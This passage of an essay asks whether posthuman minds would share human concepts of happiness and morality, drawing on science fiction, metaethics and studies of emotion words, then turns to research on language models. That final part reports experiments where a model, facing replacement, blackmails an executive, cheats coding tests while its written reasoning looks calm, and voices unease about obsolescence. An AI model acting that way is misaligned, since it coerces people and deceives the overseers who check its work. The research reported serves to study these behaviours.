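Yatima's greatest pleasure is mathematics. Citizens can install "outlooks", software that shapes what they value and find beautiful. At the end, after a journey through an enormous number of universes, Yatima's companion Paolo feels that his life is complete and chooses to end it, a choice Williams would have expected. Yatima carries on and returns to mathematics, as Fischer would have expected.

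Egan had altered happiness more drastically in *Permutation City* (1994). One character has software that gives him a new passion from time to time, and he is completely content carving thousands of table legs until the next passion arrives. The scene is easy to follow, though his happiness is quite hard to envy. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) quotes a question from the same novel about where the line falls between radically transforming yourself and dying, and readers can easily see why this might frighten someone.

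Egan does more than any of the other writers to put readers inside minds unlike their own. Yet Yatima is still curious, loyal and sometimes lonely. That may be because any mind that explores and has friends would have these traits, or because Egan needed a hero.

### A better world that would offend its inventor

The societies in these books mostly share their authors' idea of progress. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argues that a genuinely better future should shock us because it is better, not because of some hidden flaw. He imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin was intelligent and forward-looking enough to agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would also be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened". In Yudkowsky's view, utopian writers fail because they try to make their worlds comforting and safe.

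Yudkowsky then tried to write a story set in a better world where he would be out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he put it in, and he never made the world worse on purpose. He loves the idea of science as public knowledge, so he made it rude to discuss science in public, for the same reason that people don't give away the end of a film. His world has no textbooks, and everyone can have the pleasure of finding things out.

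He expected to be appalled, but the world worked better in his imagination than any of his serious proposals, and he found it dangerously attractive. He began to think that perhaps textbooks did take the fun out of science. He also wondered whether his old, reassuring picture of the future had appealed to him mainly because he lived in constant danger of permanent death or injury. Someone less frightened might prefer a more exciting one. If he is right, our idea of a happy life depends partly on the dangers we are used to, and removing them would change it.

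None of this makes the future unrecognisable. Franklin could be disgusted by our world only if he understood a good deal of it, and Yudkowsky saw enough appeal in secret science to be tempted by it. Yudkowsky also warns that shocking people doesn't prove anyone right, since the great majority of possible changes would make things worse. His experiment is very small, with one person inventing one world, and he couldn't repeat it because none of his later inventions shocked him as much.

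### Which stories reach readers

For each of these books, an author had to be able to imagine the posthumans, an editor had to buy the manuscript, and readers had to want to finish it. A society that no human could follow would probably have been excluded at the start, because no author could have imagined it.

Rucker describes applying the filter to his novel *Postsingular* (2007). While planning it, he wondered what art vastly more intelligent people would make, and he invented several "metanovels". One consists entirely of images from a single instant, and most of its audience give up within twenty minutes. Another is meant to trace everything a woman might do after waking up, but its author finishes only the first two and a half seconds. Rucker thought novel readers wouldn't want to work through a long series of intellectual games, so he left the full piece out and published it separately.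 Even in that piece, the most successful metanovelist completes her masterpiece in grief, at the moment she learns that her former boyfriend has died.

In the Los Angeles Review of Books, the critic Pawel Frelik reviews *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comic novel by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow, together with *Digital Rapture*, an anthology of Singularity stories. He was surprised at how few of the anthology's stories felt truly strange, and suggests that authors struggle to convey how alien the new world is while remaining comprehensible. The novel's hero, a Welsh potter who hates technology, has to testify before a galactic tribunal that may exterminate everyone who still has a body. Once uploaded, he can adjust his moods with sliders. Frelik wonders whether Stross and Doctorow left out emotional depth because they had decided that tension suits humans and early posthumans better than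 late ones. He admits that he is guessing, and they may simply have wanted to be funny.

Publishers print stories that readers can follow, so the intelligibility of published stories is almost no evidence of what proportion of posthuman lives would be intelligible. If novelists had imagined a thousand posthuman societies, every published book would make sense whether readers could follow ten of them or nine hundred. But even one intelligible story would count against the claim that no such story can be told, provided the character really is posthuman and not just a human described as one. Yatima is perhaps the best candidate for such a character.

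Stories about the past pass through a similar filter. Yudkowsky finds films from the 1940s and 1950s much more alien than modern films that claim to show the distant future. In a film from 1950, a man may slap a woman and nobody objects, which rarely happens in *The Lord of the Rings*. We can check stories about the past, but not stories about posthumans, against records that weren't written to please modern readers. The Pastons, a Norfolk family, wrote to one another in the fifteenth century about lawsuits, marriages and armed men attacking their house. Much of what they took for granted is strange to us now, but it is quite clear when they were frightened.

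## Would future minds share our concepts of good and bad?

In his 1993 talk, Vinge called the new era "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because he thought that frame depends on minds being isolated, largely unchanging and connected only by narrow channels, such as the Pastons' talk and writing. Speech carries roughly 40 bits of information a second, and Vinge guessed that a link through the optic nerve might carry about a million. At that rate people might send their memories instead of describing them, and it could become hard to say where one person ended and the next began. He suggested that there might be rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection, but he didn't work through an example.

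### Two friends who can merge

Suppose Ines and Marta are uploads and old friends. Each can copy a memory to the other. They can also merge into one person for a while and then separate, each keeping the other's knowledge as well as her own.

If two friends, Marta and Ines, could merge their memories, they could still betray each other. Marta might tell Ines in confidence that she is looking for a new job, and Ines might tell Marta's employer. That is a betrayal however fast the connection between them, but it is harder to hide, because the next time they merge, Marta will remember it as if she had done it herself. Ines could delete the memory beforehand, but the gap would be a warning sign that human friends lack, and it might worry Marta as much as a wiped phone worries a suspicious husband.

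Privacy between Ines and Marta might shrink to almost nothing, and they might not miss it. But if Marta then merges with a colleague, he will learn everything Ines has ever told her, including about Ines's divorce. A mild version of this problem already exists: a woman who sends her DNA to a testing company also reveals a good deal about her brother. The friends would need a new rule about whose consent a merger requires.

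Selfishness means putting yourself too far ahead of other people, so it depends partly on how many other people there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that you might not be selfish if you helped yourself instead of two others who would each gain as much as you, but you might be if there were seven. If those seven had merged their minds, we would have to decide whether they counted as seven people or one before we could say whether ignoring them was selfish.

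The concept of harm changes least. If someone attacks Marta and she copies the memory to Ines, one assault has hurt two people. That is new, but it is easy to see why it is bad. If the friends merged permanently, the resulting person could still be in pain or lose her home. As one person, the friends could no longer betray each other, but they could still cheat a neighbour.

If every mind in the world merged into one, the concepts of betrayal and selfishness would no longer apply, and Vinge would be right about a large part of the classical frame of good and evil. We would also understand why they no longer applied, just as we understand why a man alone on an island can't be rude to anyone.

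One real case partly resembles this. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian sisters born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains. Their family says that each can sense some of what the other senses. Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, and Tatiana has reportedly tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. Two girls are thin evidence, but their connection apparently hasn't prevented conflict between them.

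### Sharing a concept without agreeing

"Rude", "selfish" and "cruel", like "dangerous", are thick concepts, while "bad" and "ought" are thin. The term "thick" comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who described such concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world".

Two people can share a concept and still disagree about what falls under it. Neighbours who argue about whether it is cruel to keep a large dog in a small flat both think that cruelty involves causing suffering and is a reason not to do something. If one of them used "cruel" to mean "expensive", they would not be disagreeing about the dog. A posthuman who approved of things we hate might share our concept of goodness and apply it differently, or might have a different concept.

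In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagines a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a phrasebook that gives him their word for "good". He finds that they apply it to people who collect a lot of scalps. If a word's meaning were just the list of things people apply it to, the phrasebook would be wrong, and he and the islanders would have nothing to argue about. Hare thought the translation was correct, because the islanders use the word to commend people, as we use "good". The missionary and the islanders therefore disagree about whom to admire.

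Thick concepts are harder for outsiders to share. "Lewd" has a use only within a certain kind of sexual morality, and "industrious" is praise only for those who think people ought to work hard. John McDowell thought that an outsider who understood the facts but not the point of the evaluation couldn't learn to apply a community's moral word correctly in new cases. Someone who couldn't imagine why anybody would object to a sexual display wouldn't know which new things to call lewd, because lewd things may have nothing in common apart from what insiders see in them.

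This is a better argument for untranslatable concepts than Vinge's remarks about goldfish and flatworms, since we could be outsiders to any number of posthuman moralities. But McDowell's outsider fails because she can't enter into the insiders' point of view even in imagination, which she could do without sharing it. Plenty of people who think nothing is wrong with sexual display can predict very accurately what their grandmothers would call lewd. Some philosophers also think that thick concepts can be separated into a description and a thin evaluation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one proposal is that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of this particular instance of putting oneself first". On that account, an outsider could at least learn that the insiders were condemning something and what sort of thing it was.

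New thick concepts are also easy to make up. Ines and Marta's friends might say that someone "skims" if he merges with people to pick up their skills and then separates before they can get anything from him. No human has ever skimmed anyone, yet one sentence is enough for us to understand the word and disapprove of the skimmer. But a human made the word up, so it doesn't show that every posthuman word would be as easy for us to understand.

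Posthumans who understood our thick concepts perfectly might still give them up. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, and so condemn it. The usual reply is that the same reasoning would force people to condemn every overt sexual display as lewd. Many people see nothing wrong with such displays, and they reject the word "lewd" even though they understand it. Williams thought that a whole society could give up its thick concepts. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members had never questioned theirs, and argued that if they began to ask whether they should go on living as they did, they might lose those concepts and whatever they had known through them. Minds much more reflective than ours might therefore abandon many of our thick concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy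 notes, however, that people can stop using a concept without losing it, which is roughly what has happened to "chaste".

### The question of what to do

Thin concepts seem much harder to give up. Many philosophers think that "ought", in its most practical sense, gets its meaning from its function of settling what to do. In a review of Matti Eklund's 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, McPherson gives this function as an example of what Eklund calls a "normative role". Someone who concludes that she ought to leave the party has finished deliberating, and if she stays, others can criticise her for it.

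If this view is right, any mind that deliberates has something that functions as "ought". Bostrom's bench-building superintelligence might have to choose between opening a mine and repairing a factory. Whatever it used to mark the option it chose would be its "ought", even though it cared only about benches.

It is plausible that any mind that deliberates needs a concept of "ought", but that doesn't mean future minds would share our moral concepts. Some very powerful minds might not deliberate at all. A mind that always performed the action it scored highest, and never asked whether it was scoring actions the right way, might not need the concept. And an "ought" that applies only to building benches isn't a moral one. We could agree with a bench-building machine that it ought to repair its factory first, given its goal, but we couldn't raise with it the question of whether it ought to turn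 our houses into benches.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons invented a thought experiment to test how much two communities must have in common to share a moral concept. They adapted it from one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On a planet called Twin Earth, the lakes are full of a clear, thirst-quenching liquid that people call "water", but it consists of XYZ instead of H₂O. Putnam held that "water" refers to H₂O when we say it and to XYZ when they say it. If a visitor from Earth says "That isn't water" and her host says "Yes, it is", both are right, and they don't really disagree.

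The philosopher Richard Boyd thought that moral words work the same way. He held that "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates our use of the word. Roughly, this means that contact with the property tends, over time, to make what we say about goodness approximately true. He suggested that for humans this property might be a cluster of things that meet our needs, such as health, friendship and control over our own lives.

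The people of Moral Twin Earth, an imaginary planet, are very like us. They use "good" and "ought" when they deliberate, and they praise and blame one another. But a different property regulates their use of these words. Suppose our "ought" follows the consequences of actions, and theirs follows certain duties whatever the consequences. A dying man has made you promise to bury his savings with him, and the local hospital badly needs money. A human says you ought to give the money to the hospital, while her twin says you ought to bury it.

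Under Boyd's theory, the two speakers are in the same position as the people talking about water. Each is right about what her own word refers to, so they have nothing to argue about. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong, because the speakers disagree about what you should do with the money and so must share a concept that they would lack if Boyd's theory were true.

In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) make much the same argument with Martians. If humans and Martians met, learned each other's languages and began to trade, they would surely translate each other's moral words and "debate morally with one another". Horgan and Timmons call Boyd's kind of theory chauvinistic because it builds one group's moral standards into the meaning of the words. They add that the same problem may arise between humans. Putnam described a Harvard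 colleague who thought all government spending on welfare morally wrong, including state schools, even if poor children grew up illiterate as a result. Horgan and Timmons identify him as Robert Nozick, and suspect that no amount of further reflection would have led the two men to agree. If different properties regulated their moral words, Boyd's theory would imply that they had meant different things by "wrong" for years, and so had not really been disagreeing.

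A defender of Boyd might reduce the meaning of "good" to platitudes, such as "if an action is wrong, you ought not to do it". Humans and Martians could then share the concept, but Horgan and Timmons reply that platitudes are too weak to determine which actions the concept refers to. They conclude that moral words probably don't refer to natural properties. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, agrees that the thought experiment, if it works, would defeat any theory on which natural facts settle moral ones.

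Not everyone accepts that Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth example works. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that they haven't described it fully enough, and that it loses its appeal once it is fully described. The article also suggests a compromise, in which moral words may refer to different things on the two planets, but the last "ought" before action expresses a decision about what to do. The human and her twin would still conflict, because nobody can both bury the money and give it away. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow argue that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for philosophers who think we can analyse moral words in natural terms.

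The outcome of this dispute makes little difference to science fiction writers. If Horgan and Timmons are right, posthumans could approve of nearly everything we condemn and still share our concept of "ought". If Boyd is right, their "ought" might refer to something else, but a patient anthropologist could tell us which property they were tracking, just as a chemist could tell us what XYZ is. We would have no single word for that property, but we could describe it in a paragraph.

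However, the thought experiment can't show that very different minds would share our moral concepts, because Horgan and Timmons change only one thing about their Martians. They stipulate that the Martians resemble humans in sophistication and social institutions, and even that the two moral vocabularies translate into each other. It is much less obvious what we should say about a hivemind that had no institutions and never blamed anybody.

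### Ought and ought*

If another community could have a different "ought", we may wonder whether theirs might be better. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, explains why this question is difficult even to ask. Suppose Boyd was right about reference after all, and let "ought*" stand for the twins' word. Then "You ought to give the money to the hospital" and "You ought* to bury it" are both true. The two concepts play the same role in settling what to do, but they pick out different actions.

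You might say that you ought to do what you ought to do, not what you ought* to do. This is true, but the twins can reply, just as truly, that you ought* to do what you ought* to do. If you say there are better reasons to follow "ought", they will answer that there are better reasons* to follow "ought*". McPherson illustrates the problem with a character called Bad Guy, who does terrible things that fit his own community's concepts perfectly. Our criticisms of him are all correct, but he can answer each one with a matching and equally correct criticism of us. McPherson calls this symmetry alarming.

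Eklund argues that calling our concepts "privileged" doesn't break the symmetry. If "privileged" is normative, meaning something like "the ones we ought to use", the twins' concepts will be privileged*. If it is purely descriptive, referring for instance to how fundamental a property is in physics, it seems to change the subject, because somebody deciding how to live isn't asking about physics.

The most promising reply is to deny that the situation could arise. Perhaps the role of "ought" in settling deliberation is enough to determine what it refers to, so any two concepts with that role must refer to the same thing. In that case the human and her twin can't both be right about the money. But it is rather mysterious how that role could pick out one property and not another. Eklund also thinks a similar problem would remain, because a more exotic community might organise its whole evaluative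 life around concepts that don't correspond to ours one to one. He doubts that there is a reasonable solution for someone who believes that reality itself favours certain actions. His own view may be that there are facts about what we ought to do and facts about what we ought* to do, and no further question about which to follow.

McPherson admires Eklund's book but complains that it never gives a very rich account of what a normative role is, although much depends on it. The less the role requires of a mind, the more minds will share it, and the less we'll learn about a mind from knowing that it does.

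Eklund's problem is frightening in a different way from the science fiction writers' worry, because we understand Bad Guy. We can see that "ought*" plays the same role for him as "ought" does for us, and that we can't prove him wrong in terms he is bound to accept. Only the exotic community comes close to being unrecognisable, and if Davidson was right about translation, we would have to understand much of what its members did before we could tell that they were evaluating anything.

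### Needs and hidden values

Philippa Foot later offered a way to judge creatures that don't share our standards. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she started from plants and animals. An owl that can't see in the dark is defective, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt. We can say this without liking owls or wolves, because the standard comes from how each species lives and what it needs. Foot thought that moral goodness in humans has the same structure. Humans need to be able to rely on one another, for example, so someone who breaks promises whenever it suits him has a defect, as the wolf does.

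Posthumans would probably have different needs and so different virtues. Ines and Marta might need promises less than we do, since each could look into the other's intentions, and they might need a virtue that stopped them from merging too readily with anyone who seemed nice. We could use Foot's method to work out their needs and virtues from the outside, as a zoologist does with wolves. The same concept of good would then apply to them and to us, although different things would count as good.

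However, the method only works if there is a settled way of life to study. Wolves have lived in much the same way for a very long time, but if a posthuman redesigned herself every year, it would be hard to say what kind of thing she was, and so what would count as a defect in her. Foot's theory can also count something as a good member of its species even though it harms others, as a thriving tapeworm harms its host.

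In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), the American philosopher David Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't doesn't value smoking. The main ideal condition is that we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible. Something can therefore be a value for people who have never come across it. A boy who has never heard music, for example, might already be disposed to love it.

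In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), Bostrom used this theory to argue that some posthuman ways of living that our present minds can't appreciate may still be valuable to us now, because of dispositions we already have. If he is right, we might fail to recognise anything good in a posthuman life and be wrong by our own standards.

The idea is attractive, but much depends on what it takes to become acquainted with these values. Dry sugar is soluble because it would dissolve if you put it in water. A block of wood isn't soluble just because a chemist could turn it into sugar first. If the boy only needs to hear some music to love it, he already had the disposition to love it. If engineers would have to install a new part of his brain before he could enjoy something, they might be creating the disposition rather than discovering it. Many posthuman pleasures would presumably require that kind of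 rebuilding, though the line between teaching someone and rebuilding him isn't sharp.

Lewis's theory also faces a version of the Moral Twin Earth problem. If value depends on what "we" would want, a community with different dispositions might mean something else by "value", and the two communities would again have nothing to argue about. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* describes how the philosopher Sean Holland extended Horgan and Timmons's argument to theories that define value by people's responses, and replies that the extension succeeds only against the most direct of these theories.

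### When happiness meant luck

With no posthumans to study, we can instead compare how speakers of different human languages understand happiness. *Concepts of happiness across time and cultures* (Oishi, Graham and colleagues, 2013) compares dictionary definitions from 30 nations. Collaborators around the world each chose the local word closest to "happiness" and translated its entry in the most authoritative dictionary. Two assistants then scored each definition for the idea of luck or good fortune, from 0 if it was absent to 3 if it was the primary meaning.

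The average score was about 1.5, and the nations differed widely. The two assistants' scores agreed well, with a correlation of 0.80. The Norwegian entry for *lykke* is an example of what they were looking for. It lists destiny first, then luck and good living conditions, and a deep and lasting feeling of enjoyment only fourth.

The researchers also read Webster's dictionaries from 1850 onwards and every US State of the Union address from 1790 to 2010, and compared how often books published since 1800 used "happy nation" and "happy person". They conclude that the most common definition of happiness across cultures and periods was good luck and favourable circumstances, and that in American English a definition based on pleasant feelings replaced it.

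The ancient Greek word *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness", also contains the idea of luck, since it originally suggested having a good spirit on one's side. Oishi and colleagues recount a disagreement about Priam, the virtuous king of Troy, who lost his family and his city in a war. Plato thought Priam had lived a happy life, but Aristotle thought he had not, because his good luck had not lasted. They were arguing about the same concept, whereas an American who says that Priam can't have been happy because he felt miserable may be using a different one.

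So a central evaluative word can change its meaning a great deal. But English speakers kept the older concept after the word changed. They call it good fortune, and they still speak of a happy accident. Anyone can follow the change once it is explained, and both meanings are plainly things to hope for. The method may also make the world's languages look a little more alike than they are, because the collaborators had to start by choosing a counterpart for an English word.

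Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, partly avoided that difficulty by studying which emotions share a word. English speakers use "funny" for both amusing and strange things, which suggests that they see some connection between the two. Persian has a word for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for both grief and anxiety. The researchers collected such cases from 2,474 languages and mapped 24 emotion concepts for each of 20 language families, placing concepts close together if they often shared a word.

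The maps varied considerably, and language families spoken near each other tended to have similar ones, probably because their speakers had traded and mixed. Yet all the families separated emotions mainly by whether they were pleasant or unpleasant and by how much they stirred the body. Grief might be close to regret in one family's map and to anxiety in another's, but it was among the unpleasant emotions in both.

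That agreement across 2,474 languages is limited evidence about future minds. Many of the languages descend from common ancestors and have borrowed from their neighbours, and all their speakers are humans, who were once hungry babies and whose hearts beat faster when they are frightened. An upload with no heart might not sort her feelings by how much they stirred up her body, and might care more about how many of her copies had felt them. The division between pleasant and unpleasant is more likely to last, because any mind that learns from its successes and failures needs some way to tell them apart, though it might do so without feeling anything.

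The differences between human languages are a more useful guide to the future because they show the least that we know concepts can change. English speakers changed the meaning of "happiness" from good fortune to a feeling without altering their brains, and people who could alter their brains might change it much further.

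## What do present AI systems show about non-human use of these concepts?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, have never had a body or a childhood but use words like "danger" and "happy" fluently. No other non-human system does, so they are the nearest thing we have to a test case for posthumans.

People can easily confuse three questions about an AI system: whether it represents danger, whether that representation affects what it does, and whether it feels anything. For example, a novelist writing about a man trapped in a burning house has the idea of terror in mind, and it determines what she makes him do next, but she may be comfortable herself.

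### Emotion vectors inside Claude

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to predict the next word. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, searched these numbers for emotion concepts. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 200,000 stories in all. They told it not to use the word or its synonyms, so a story about fear had to convey it through details such as trembling hands.

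They then averaged the activations for each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

v(afraid) = average activation in "afraid" stories − average activation across all emotions

The result, called an emotion vector, is a direction in the space of activations. Patterns common in emotionally neutral conversations were also removed. The further a new passage's activations lie in the "afraid" direction, the more the passage involves fear.

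One of their tests nearly tests for the concept of danger. In it, a cheerful user writes that a dose of the painkiller Tylenol has taken all the pain away, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became much more active in the later stages of processing. The rest of the message was unchanged, including the user's claim to feel great, so the vector can't have been responding to frightened language.

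Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the 171 vectors with one another. The main difference, accounting for 26 per cent of the variation, ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The next, at 15 per cent, separated calm emotions from more agitated ones. In an earlier study, people had rated 45 of the same emotions for pleasantness and arousal. The vectors' positions had a correlation of 0.81 with the pleasantness ratings and 0.66 with the arousal ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

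Jackson and colleagues found the same two dimensions in human languages. Claude has no body for emotions to arouse, but it sorts emotions along these dimensions too, presumably because it learned about them from people who have bodies. Sofroniew and colleagues weren't surprised by the match, and they expect that a much simpler program given the same stories would show something similar. They also note that their method could find concepts such as hunger and physical soreness. Claude can represent hunger although it never eats, so a system can have a concept that doesn't apply to it.

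### Making the model more desperate

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to or subtracted them from the model's activations while it was running, a technique they call steering.

The researchers first asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, and used its choices to give each of the 64 activities an Elo score, the type of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering the model towards "blissful" while it read about an activity raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering it towards "hostile" lowered the score by 303. By the usual Elo formula, if two activities had started level, the model would then choose the steered one about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

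The effects on more complicated behaviour were also large. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, an email assistant that learns that a new system is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22 per cent of runs. Slightly strengthening "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, and slightly weakening "calm" raised it to 66 per cent. Weakening "desperate" or strengthening "calm" by the same amount reduced it to zero.

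Other emotions had effects that a novelist might have predicted. A little extra anger increased blackmail, but a lot made the model tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage. Reducing nervousness made it blackmail Kyle more often and express fewer moral doubts. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the vectors must represent more than general goodness or badness, which makes them more like thick concepts than thin ones.

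In another experiment, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but it could not pass them all honestly. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers strongly weakened "desperate", and about 70 per cent when they strongly strengthened it. In one run with "desperate" strengthened, the model's written reasoning stayed methodical while it cheated, so someone reading only the words would have found no sign of desperation.

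These experiments are good evidence that the representations guide behaviour. Steering is artificial, and the researchers used an early version of the model for the blackmail test because the finished one too often detected that it was being tested. But even without steering, the "desperate" representation tended to be more active in versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail.

### Functional emotions and felt ones

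Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that its representations of emotion concepts make it behave somewhat as a person with the emotion would. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think this leaves out much of what emotions do. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up her decisions and prepares her body to act, and these changes last for a while. They see no such reorganisation in Claude, whose emotion vectors influence its output as any other feature of the context would. They add that human fear has no single consistent pattern in the brain, so a consistent "afraid" vector looks to them more like a representation of the word's meaning than an emotion.

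The point about consistency is weaker than it looks, because averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a single vector however much the individual stories varied. The point about reorganisation is stronger, though some of the steered runs look disorganised in a human way. When the researchers steered the model away from calm, its reasoning broke into capital letters and kept interrupting itself. But the steering forced these changes, and the researchers found no lasting mood in the model. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. A model can look back at earlier text, so it may not have to maintain a mood as a brain does. According to Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, it is debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach us anything about those in biological brains.

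Goldenberg and Gross point out that a frightened crowd can narrow its attention and decide faster even though the fear belongs to no single body. They would accept similar evidence from a machine without requiring it to have a body or conscious feelings. We could apply the same standard to posthumans without first finding out what their experience was like.

None of this shows whether a language model feels anything, a question Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly leave open. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories, much as a novelist uses one idea of terror for all her characters.

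Asking the model doesn't help much either. The researchers asked how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would withdraw it. An early version, trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, answered that it had no strong fear of being shut down. The finished version answered that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The assistant training changed the answer, and we can't tell which answer was more accurate, if either was.

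### Do models want anything?

A desire theorist would care less about what a model feels than about whether it wants anything. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that language models have coherent values. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for numbers that would explain each model's choices, giving every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

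P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap into a probability. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both spreads are 1, the gap is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

If a model chose haphazardly, no set of numerical values would predict its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions improved as models grew larger. The largest models showed circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1 per cent of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

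Critics doubt that these choices reveal much about a model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned whether surveys of models' cultural values measure the model rather than the survey's design. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that Mazeika and colleagues treat any leftover inconsistency as random variation.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. A model that would rather clean up a river than build a library should still prefer the river if the clean-up becomes more thorough. They made 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. For each ladder and alternative, a model passed only if it chose each version over the alternative at least as often as it chose any worse version. The table shows how often three models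 from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family passed, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

One small dip is enough to fail this strict test, and people might not always pass it either. But the full-sized model did worse than Mini, which is some evidence against the claim that values become more coherent as models grow.

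A model may rank outcomes coherently without being motivated by the ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. Judges who could not see the prize preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2 per cent of comparisons, no better than chance.

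Urging the models to try hard produced work that won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so they could have done better. They also took some account of consequences, because when the prize was money for a harmful cause, their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. But some of the prizes were human lives, and we would expect someone who cared which lives were saved to try at least a little harder for them, even though a conscientious translator might also work equally hard for any decent charity.

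*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which language models' stated preferences differ substantially from those revealed by their choices. This is a problem for the idea that we can recognise an alien mind's well-being once we know what it wants, because we can ask a language model as many questions as we like in English and still not know whether it wants anything.

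### Stories that give away their endings

Language models also write stories, but Tian and colleagues found in 2024 that these had little tension, and newer models still have the problem. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures tension by stopping after each sentence of a story and having a language model predict the ending 100 times. A second model then counts how many predictions are wrong. If 85 are wrong, the ending is still hard to predict at that point in the story.

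In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man walks a woman home and looks round her tiny flat. Nobody's life is in danger, but 91 per cent of the way through the story, 45 of the 100 predictions about what the pair would do were still wrong.

The table compares fiction from *The New Yorker*, two collections of amateur stories and stories by ten leading models. It also gives their scores on EQ-Bench, a popular test in which a language model marks creative writing out of 100.

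| Stories | EQ-Bench score | Predictions that miss, on average | Predictions that miss in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 78.6 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Amateur, selected | 60.9 | 69.3% | 31.1% |
| Amateur, unselected | 45.8 | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| Ten leading models | 81.9 | 63.0% | 21.5% |

The models' stories were the most predictable, especially near the end, but the model that marked them gave them the highest scores. None of the 22 criteria it used was about tension. Sui and colleagues say adding one wouldn't solve the problem, because model judges tend to give urgent language high scores whether or not the story withholds any information. They also cite a 2025 study by Matlin and colleagues, which found that language models can't reliably measure suspense.

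A story can be unpredictable without being tense. One of the *New Yorker* stories, "Poor Girl", had an average miss rate of 92.5 per cent that hardly changed from start to finish. A reader whose beliefs never changed would feel no suspense, according to Ely and colleagues' formula. Sui and colleagues accept that their measure captures only one ingredient of tension. They asked five expert readers to rate the tension in six stories, and the readers' ranking agreed with the measure on 11 of the 15 pairs of stories. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

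The researchers also found a partial remedy, which was to have a model analyse a good published story scene by scene, then plan a new one, specifying what each scene would reveal or withhold. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the average miss rate from 60.6 to 74.9 per cent, close to *The New Yorker*, and the rate in the last fifth from 13.7 to 34.0 per cent. So the model could make a story much tenser when it had a detailed plan. A writer can understand suspense and still write a dull novel, so the model's usual failure doesn't show that it lacks the concept.

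### Concepts learned from us

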